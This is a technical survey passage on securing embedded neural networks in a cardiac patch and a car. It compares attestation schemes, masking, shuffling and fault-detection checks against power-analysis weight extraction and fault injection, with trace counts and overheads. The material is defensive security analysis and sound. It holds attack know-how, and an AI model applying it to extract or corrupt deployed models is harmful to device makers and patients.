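*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which goes further by letting other tasks interrupt the program. It runs on the same type of board as VECODI, alongside an unmodified FreeRTOS. Whenever another task takes over, the Secure World saves the program's state, marks its memory as Secure, and records when the interruption begins and ends. If other code then tries to use the program's memory or sensors, PEARTS logs the attempt and allows it. The signed report includes this log, and the verifier decides whether to trust the result.

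An interrupt that arrived while the program was running reached its handler within 119 clock cycles, about a microsecond. The eight test programs took 10.6 to 19.8% longer with PEARTS when no other task was running, and up to 26.8% longer alongside eight other tasks. Finishing a report took at most 0.14 ms, compared with 230 ms for signing in VECODI. PEARTS was faster because it used a MAC and the chip's cryptographic hardware instead of a public-key signature. But with a MAC, the verifier shares the device's key and could forge proofs.

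PEARTS suits a safety-critical device better because its security checks never block an urgent task, but it doesn't hide the model. It gives other code access to the program's memory on request, which would expose any weights stored there. A combined design could block access only to the weights, since no legitimate task needs to read them. None of the tests used a neural network, so the slowdown for the patch's model is unknown.

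PEARTS also leaves scheduling to the operating system. Malware that controls the operating system can delay the program indefinitely or interfere with every run. The verifier would detect that something was wrong, but the patient would still have no trustworthy result.

### Attestation in small steps

Remote attestation has a similar conflict with deadlines. If malware can interrupt the measurement, it can copy itself to a part of memory that the device has already checked. The usual defence is to turn off interrupts until the device has measured everything.

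An earlier method, SMARM, divides the memory into blocks, measures them in a secret random order, and turns off interrupts only for one block at a time. Malware doesn't know which block comes next. If it moves to a random one of n blocks after every measurement, it escapes a complete pass with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.37

when n is large. Seven passes reduce this to 0.37⁷, or less than 0.1%.

In *SMARM+*, Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026) tested the method alongside a task that had to run 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second. With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, the task ran at close to its normal rate. The rate fell to 55–75% of normal with 2,048-byte blocks and to about 30% with 4,096-byte blocks. Small blocks are therefore necessary, but storing their secret order takes up Secure memory.

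SMARM+ offers two ways to save that memory. One stores a single bit per block to mark whether the device has measured it. The other stores no order and encrypts a counter to calculate which block to measure next.

| Method, with 1,024-byte blocks | Secure memory for the order | Time per pass | Energy per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMARM | 576 bytes | 490 ms | 145 mJ |
| SMARM+ with one bit per block | 64 bytes | 526 ms | 153 mJ |
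| SMARM+ with an encrypted counter | 16 bytes | 726 ms | 221 mJ |

At this block size, the one-bit version is the best compromise unless Secure memory is extremely scarce. Seven passes take about 3.7 seconds and 1.1 joules, so checking the patch hourly for two weeks would use 360 joules, or about 15% of a 225 mAh coin cell. The energy figures are for a whole development board, so a patch should need less.

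SMARM+ provides evidence only that approved software is installed. It does not show which program produced a particular alarm, and it may miss malware that exists only in working memory. It could run in the background while a system like PEARTS proves which program produced selected results.

### Who checks the proof

A hospital server is well suited to verifying the patch's results, because a check that takes a few seconds still leaves time to respond. Like the patch, the server can pass on an unproven alarm, marked as unverified, but treat an unproven "no abnormal beats" as a gap in monitoring. A long gap should trigger a call to the patient.

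The patch could add each result to a running hash in protected memory and sign the hash once a minute, instead of signing a separate proof for every beat. Signing proofs only for alarms would not be enough, because malware that suppresses alarms would leave nothing to check.

**A fleet operator** can attest parked cars and find any that run an outdated or altered model. TrustZone-M isn't available on a car's perception computer, so this requires other methods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, offer one for language models on larger Arm processors. Protected software regularly picks a few of the model's layers, runs stored inputs through them and looks for a watermark in the outputs. If the device checks k of N layers in each round and an attacker has replaced t of them, the chance of missing the change in r rounds is

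[C(N − t, k) ÷ C(N, k)]ʳ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from N. With one replaced layer out of 32 and four checked each time, a single round misses it 87.5% of the time, and 20 rounds miss it about 7% of the time.

The method is designed to stop resellers from running unauthorised models on a manufacturer's hardware, and it is less suited to cars. A watermark that survives small changes may not reveal a few flipped bits. Zhang and colleagues therefore also monitor the model's memory for changes, but this works only if the operating system can be trusted. When a check fails, the device resets itself, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

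**Another chip in the car** can check results much faster than a distant server. For example, a braking controller could share a MAC key with the perception computer. The controller could then forge proofs, but this would add little risk because it already controls the brakes. Creating the proof also takes time. On the microcontrollers tested, VECODI's signature took long enough for a car at 30 metres a second to travel 7 metres. PEARTS finished its report in 0.14 ms, during which the car would travel 4 millimetres.

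When the model detects a pedestrian, the controller should still brake without waiting for the proof. It can cancel the stop a moment later if the proof fails and radar shows a clear road. A proof that arrives after an impact is too late to prevent it, so proofs are mainly useful for deciding whether to trust the next result. If proofs fail or stop arriving for longer than a set limit, such as 0.2 seconds, the controller should switch to the fallback that doesn't use the model.

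After a crash, investigators could also use stored proofs to determine which model and program had produced each output, even if someone had replaced the car's software since the crash. The car would have to keep the proofs in memory that the perception computer can't rewrite. It would also have to keep hashes of the camera images there, because a proof like VECODI's doesn't record the images.

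## Defending against physical measurement and injected faults

Even when a model is signed and kept in isolated memory, the chip's power use can reveal information about the weights, and a voltage glitch or an electromagnetic pulse can change the model's output. Defences against measurement make the power use harder to link to the weights, while those against faults repeat or check the computation. Most research covers only one of the two problems.

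### Splitting a weight into random shares

Correlation analysis works because the attacker can guess a weight and predict the numbers the chip would handle if the guess were right. Masking prevents this by splitting a secret number into random parts, called shares, and computing on each share separately.

Suppose the secret weight is 5 and the chip calculates modulo 256, so it subtracts 256 whenever a result gets too large. The chip picks a random number, say 200, and calculates the share that completes it:

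5 = 200 + 61 (mod 256)

The sum is 261, and 261 − 256 = 5. For the next inference the chip might use 17 and 244. Each share on its own is a random number, so the power the chip uses to process it gives no information about the weight.

If the input is 3, the chip multiplies both shares by 3. The first product is 600, or 88 after subtracting 256 twice, and the second is 183. They add up to 271, or 15 modulo 256, which is 3 × 5. The chip can therefore compute a neuron's whole sum without handling the real weights. An 8-bit network adds its products in a 32-bit format, so in practice the shares would need 32 bits too.

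Splitting values into shares fails if the chip applies the activation function to each share separately. Suppose a neuron's sum is −3, which the chip stores as 253 and has split into 100 and 153. ReLU should replace −3 with 0, but it leaves 100 unchanged and turns 153, which stands for −103, into 0, so the shares add up to 100. To get the right answer, the chip has to work out the sign of the sum without combining the shares, which takes many small steps and fresh random numbers.

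*MaskedNet* (2019) introduced masking circuits for a network's sums, its activation function and its final choice of the highest score. *BoMaNet* (2020) extended masking to every operation by breaking each addition into simple logic gates. On a reconfigurable chip, this added only 3.5% to the running time but took 5.9 times the circuit area. Another design used 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy, according to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023).

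Masking with two shares protects against an attacker who measures one moment of the computation at a time. An attacker who combines measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share can still find the weight, but needs many more traces. Physical effects can also weaken masking that is secure in theory. *Make Shuffling Great Again* mentions a masked network that attackers later broke through power leakage caused by heat. All these masked networks used purpose-built circuits, so we can't infer much from them about how fast masking would run as software on the patch's microcontroller.

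### Shuffling the order of operations

Shuffling adds a neuron's products in a new random order for every inference, so an attacker no longer knows which weight a given moment in the trace corresponds to. Because the patch uses integer arithmetic, the result is identical to the last bit in any order, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat clinical tests.

Shuffling the order of a neuron's multiplications weakens the leak but doesn't remove it. If a neuron has 300 inputs, the multiplication the attacker wants happens at a given moment in only about one trace out of 300, which reduces the correlation there by a factor of about 300. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, so it rises about 90,000-fold. An attacker can limit the increase to about 300-fold by summing each trace over all 300 multiplications, because the sum always includes the right one, though with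 300 times as much noise variance.

Fillo and colleagues recovered an unshuffled weight with 171 traces under favourable conditions. By this estimate, shuffling would raise the number of traces needed to between 51,000 and 15 million. At 9 milliseconds per inference, an attacker who could feed beats directly to the patch's model would need between eight minutes and a day and a half to collect them.

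The random order can itself leak. The usual shuffling method, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, picks each position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) attributes the leak to this division, because an attacker who can read it from the power trace can put the shuffled pieces back in order. An earlier proposal estimated that extracting even a small shuffled network would take 47 million measurements, but it assumed the order stayed secret.

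*BlackJack* moves the shuffling into hardware, which doesn't help a manufacturer that buys ready-made chips. *Make Shuffling Great Again* keeps it in software, replaces the division with additions and subtractions, and masks the numbers involved. On a Cortex-M4, a few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight from an unprotected network. With shuffling, the attack failed to recover the weight even with 50,000 traces, although it still found the sign. The calculated slowdown from the protection was 4 to 10%. The researchers tested a neuron with only seven inputs, which favours the attacker, but they analysed each point in the trace separately and left other ways of processing the traces to future work.

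### PermuteV: shuffling inside the processor

*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) adds a small circuit to Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor, to generate the shuffled order of a loop's steps as the program runs. To save space, the circuit starts at a random point in the loop and shuffles blocks of four or eight steps. A modified compiler produces the matching instructions.

The processor ran on a reconfigurable chip at 50 MHz, and the attacks used up to a million traces of its electromagnetic emissions. The test program multiplied and added lists of 16 to 64 numbers, as a single neuron does. With 16 numbers, the attacks recovered each weight from the unprotected processor after 22 to about 1,100 traces. On the protected processor, an attacker who had to recover the weights in sequence recovered only the first.

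A stronger attacker, who already knew all the earlier weights, recovered 10 of 16 weights with blocks of four and 4 of 16 with blocks of eight. The last weight always leaks to this attacker, because the final sum is the same in any order. Longer lists were safer, and the layers of real networks are usually longer.

PermuteV's circuit added 4.1 to 6.4% to the logic on the chip. Narkthong and Xu argue that it adds almost no running time, because the loops contain as many instructions as before, but they didn't time a complete network. They put the slowdown from their earlier defence, ShuffleV, at 13.7 to 41.8%. ShuffleV needs no changes to the software, while PermuteV needs a new compiler as well as a new chip.

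### No TPU Left Behind: several versions of each layer

Some accelerators perform many multiplications at once in a fixed pattern, so a developer can't shuffle them. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (*No TPU Left Behind*, 2025, revised 2026) protect one such chip, Google's Edge TPU, by changing the model. They train two or more versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same function, and randomly choose one version of each layer for every inference. The training method rewards differences between the versions and makes every combination of layer versions work.

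The team measured leakage with a standard test. It records one set of traces for a fixed input and another for random inputs, and calculates

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

where μ is the average signal in each set, σ² its variance and N the number of traces. A value above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. Switching between versions increases the variance, which lowers t.

| Network | Protected layers | Versions | Inference time | Model size | Change in peak t |
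|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Both | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | First layer 155 → 152, second 312 → 101 |
| Photo classifier | All | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | First layer −10%, others −48 to −93% |
| EfficientNet, a large image network | First two | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −71% and −49% |

The slowdown reached 5.6 times for a digit classifier with six versions. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. With eight versions and much stronger pressure to differ, t-values for most of the digit classifier's second layer dropped below 4.5, though the peak stayed slightly above. That test used 20,000 traces, while the one in the table used 100,000. For the same leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a value of 4.5 in the smaller test would be about 10 in the larger one.

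The first layer's score stayed high, at 42, partly because the test also reacts to the input, which this method doesn't hide. Kurian and colleagues measured leakage but did not try to recover weights, so it is unknown how much the method would slow an actual attack. By a simple estimate, using two equally likely versions only roughly quadruples the number of traces needed, because a correct guess at one version fits half the traces and so halves the correlation. Because every combination of versions works, an attacker who recovers one version of each layer has a usable model.

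In a medical device, the random choice is itself a drawback because the patch could label the same heartbeat normal on one run and abnormal on the next. The manufacturer would have to show that every combination is safe.

### Repeating the computation

The simplest defence against faults is to run the model twice and compare the answers. This more than doubles the computation, according to Mueller-Gritschneder, Kappes and Geier in *Low Overhead SW-based HW Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications* (2025). Huckelberry and colleagues consider repetition too resource-intensive for tinyML devices in general. That judgement looks too strict for the patch, since its model runs for 9 milliseconds out of every second.

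Repetition works well against a disturbance that affects only one run. If a pulse succeeds 13% of the time, as in the hardest LATCH experiment, it would produce the same fault in both runs less than 2% of the time. But the voltage drops in that study succeeded almost every time, and an attacker who can time one drop can probably time a second. Repetition also fails if the fault persists. The Neural Compute Stick kept its damaged model until someone reloaded it, so a second run would have given the same wrong answer.

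Many chips for cars already contain redundancy that can help defend against injected faults. Two processor cores run the same program in lockstep, one often slightly behind the other, and a circuit compares their results. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and self-tests look for failed parts. Manufacturers include these features to deal with radiation and ageing, so the security team pays nothing extra for them.

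The cores still share one piece of silicon. Electronic Specifier's *Safety-critical MCUs* warns that this makes common-cause faults, which affect both cores at once, more important. A glitch in a shared power supply is one example. If a fault corrupts a weight before either core reads it, both cores calculate the same wrong answer and the comparison does not detect the error.

Wiersma and Pareja tested microcontrollers with the highest automotive safety rating, ASIL D, and found that their safety mechanisms did not adequately protect against fault injection. Such chips mostly rely on lockstep, according to InfoconDB's *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*. Each attack set-up took about a week to prepare, after which an attacker could repeat the attack in less than an hour.

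The patch can detect more faults if it stores a second copy of its weights with every bit inverted. The weight 5 is then 00000101 in the first copy and 11111010 in the second. A laser that can only turn a 0 into a 1 changes the first copy to −123 by setting its top bit. That bit is already 1 in the second copy, so the weight there still reads as 5 and the patch detects the mismatch. The second copy would take another 180 KB of flash.

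As with TrustZone-M, resisting a single fault may not be enough. Abdellatif and Hériveaux found that a security chip from Analog Devices resisted single laser faults, and then studied it using two faults.

### Low-cost checks in software

In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications* (2023), Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues check a layer's result without calculating it twice. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 5 and 6, and two neurons with weights (2, 3) and (4, 1). The neurons' sums are

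2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28 and 4 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 26

which add up to 54. The developer has already added the weights for each input, 2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 1 = 4, and stored these totals. During inference, the chip calculates 6 × 5 + 4 × 6, which is also 54. If a fault turns the 28 into 30, the two results no longer agree.

For a layer with 300 inputs and 32 neurons, this takes at most 332 extra multiplications, compared with 9,600 to repeat the calculation. It doesn't cover the later steps, such as rescaling and the activation function, so the software performs those twice.

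The researchers simulated 200,000 inferences for each version of four benchmark networks, flipping one random bit in the processor's registers each time. The table shows how often the flip changed the output unnoticed, adjusted for the longer running time.

| Network | Unnoticed errors without checks | With checks | Extra time | Extra time with older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 35.5% | 0.19% | 10.5% | 135.8% |
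| Spoken keywords | 17.5% | 0.03% | 23.5% | 45.1% |
| Person detection | 13.7% | 0.18% | 24.6% | 48.9% |
| Photo classification | 27.8% | 0.07% | 14.4% | 17.1% |

The checks increased memory use by less than 5%. The anomaly detector consists mainly of the same kind of layer as the patch's autoencoder, so its 10.5% overhead is the best available guide to the overhead on the patch. Rejecting values outside a normal range has less overhead, but it doesn't work for 8-bit networks because their intermediate values already use the whole 8-bit range.

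Random errors alone may not justify even this overhead. Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues quote a rate of 600 errors per billion hours for each megabit of memory. At that rate, the patch's 218 KB of working memory would have one flipped bit in about 2,800 two-week uses, and many flips do no harm. Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues suggest that using the same computing time for a larger model could gain more accuracy than errors would lose. However, a larger model doesn't detect errors or protect against someone who causes them on purpose.

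Almost all this evidence comes from simulation. An exception is *Laser and Radiation Testing of Compiler-based Protection for Multi-Bit Upsets*, in which Baroffio, López and colleagues tested a software protection with a laser and with radioactive particles.

### Checking and encoding the weights

A device can also check the weights while the model is in use. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways to do this. RADAR stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. It detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18, with less than 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of memory. HASHTAG compares hashes of the weights with stored values and reportedly detected every attack, with 0.01% more computation and 1.8 KB of memory.

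DeepNcode makes harmful changes harder by storing each weight in a longer code. In the normal 4-bit format, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping the top bit turns one into the other. In DeepNcode's 7-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001, so an attacker has to flip all seven bits. Velčický and colleagues chose the code this way because 80% of the changes made by published attacks on 8-bit networks involved the top bit.

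The codes for 8-bit weights are 12 to 14 bits long, so they take 50 to 75% more memory. On average, attacks would need 11 to 12 times as many bit flips. The researchers calculated this without injecting faults, by taking the weight changes chosen by existing attacks and counting the flips those changes would need in the new code.

Decoding took about 37% as long as one inference on a PC. The researchers suggest decoding only occasionally, because Rowhammer is slow. At the rate they cite, 0.31 flips a second, the 74 flips needed in one of their easier cases would take about four minutes. They give 23 seconds, apparently because they multiplied by the rate instead of dividing. An electromagnetic pulse is far quicker and can damage thousands of weights at once. But only one in 16 random 12-bit patterns is a valid code, so a device that rejects invalid patterns would almost certainly detect damage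 on that scale.

### An attacker who knows the check

Detection rates measured with random errors are weak evidence of how well a defence detects changes made by an attacker who has studied it. If the totals stored by Sharif and colleagues are plain sums, an attacker can lower one neuron's weight for an input and raise another's for the same input by the same amount, and the check still passes. A simple checksum on a stored file has the same weakness. The researchers allow factors other than 1 in the sum, but an attacker who can read these factors may still find changes that cancel out.

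| Defence | Tested against | Result | What an informed attacker could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums in each layer | Random flips, simulated | Unnoticed errors down to 0.03–0.19% | Two weight changes that cancel out |
| RADAR | Bit-flip attacks | 96.1% detected | One more flip, in the checksum |
| HASHTAG | Bit-flip attacks | 100% detected | Changing the stored hashes |
| DeepNcode | Published attacks, flips calculated | 11–12 times as many flips | Other weight changes that need fewer flips |
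| Lockstep and related safety features | Physical fault injection | Inadequate protection | The same attack again |

Velčický and colleagues point out RADAR's weakness, but their own method has a similar one, because the factor of 11 to 12 assumes that the attacker still wants the same changes. The shortest 8-bit code guarantees only that changing one valid weight into another takes at least three bit flips. An attacker who knew the code would look for harmful changes that need close to three flips. The guarantee also ends once the device decodes the weights into working memory, where one flip is again enough to change a weight.

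An attacker can also target the program instead of the data. Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues report that standard software protections are not very good at detecting skipped instructions. Their tool CompaSeC combines the techniques that worked best against skips, and they tested it in simulation on a program that checks software at start-up.

The patch could make the layer checksums harder to evade by choosing secret random factors at each startup and recalculating the totals from weights whose signature it has just checked. This takes about as long as one inference.

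### What each defence would cost the patch

This estimate assumes 9 milliseconds per inference, one heartbeat a second and a chip that draws 30 milliwatts while it computes. The unprotected model uses 0.27 millijoules per beat, or about 327 joules in two weeks, which is 13% of the energy in a 225 mAh coin cell. The radio and the heart sensor use additional energy.

| Defence | Assumed extra computing | Added time per beat | Added energy in two weeks | Share of the coin cell |
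|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking in software | 100–400% (a guess) | 9–36 ms | 327–1,306 J | 13–54% |
| Shuffling in software | 4–10% | 0.4–0.9 ms | 13–33 J | 0.5–1.3% |
| PermuteV | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Layer versions, computed as on the Edge TPU | 158–457% | 14–41 ms | 516–1,493 J | 21–61% |
| Running the model twice | 100% | 9 ms | 327 J | 13% |
| Checksums in each layer | 10.5% | 0.9 ms | 34 J | 1.4% |
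| RADAR | Up to 1% | Up to 0.1 ms | Up to 3 J | 0.1% |
| DeepNcode, decoding every time | 37% | 3.3 ms | 122 J | 5% |

Several of these percentages come from other chips and networks, so they are only rough estimates of the overhead. The Edge TPU can't choose between versions with an ordinary branch, so it has to compute all of them. A microcontroller can compute just one, which would add almost no time but use about 180 KB of flash for each additional version. DeepNcode would need another 90 to 135 KB.

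The patch has enough time to run these defenses, with 333 milliseconds per beat even at 180 beats a minute. Its battery can't support the most energy-intensive options, but layer checksums and software shuffling together would use less than 3% of the charge.

The vehicle computer has much less time to spare. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), an accelerator for satellites, can turn on redundancy for critical tasks only, but its throughput falls by 48% while redundancy is on. A car's perception model is critical whenever the car is driving itself, so the manufacturer would have to use roughly twice the hardware or process about half as many images per second.

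### Defences measured together

Researchers have tested a few combinations of defences. *Make Shuffling Great Again* tested shuffling with a masked random order, and Sharif and colleagues tested layer checksums with repeated activation steps. Wiersma and Pareja attacked chips with all their safety mechanisms switched on. None of these studies combined a defence against measurement with one against faults on the same network, so the overheads in the table may not be additive, and the protection may not be either.

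Some defenses should reinforce each other. If the chip also shuffles the order in which it computes a layer's neurons, an attacker who wants to disturb one neuron out of 32 has to guess when the chip will compute it. A pulse that works 13% of the time would then disturb the right neuron about 0.4% of the time.

Some defenses against injected faults could make physical measurement attacks easier. Running the model twice gives an attacker two traces of the same computation, which makes it easier to average out noise. DeepNcode's decoder handles the real weights, so it could leak them before masking begins.

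Masking and shuffling also depend on a random number generator, which a fault could stop. If the generator always returns 0, the chip splits a weight of 5 into shares of 0 and 5, and the second share is the weight itself. The network still gives correct answers, so neither a second run nor a checksum would reveal the problem. A patch that relies on random numbers for protection therefore has to test the generator while it is in use.
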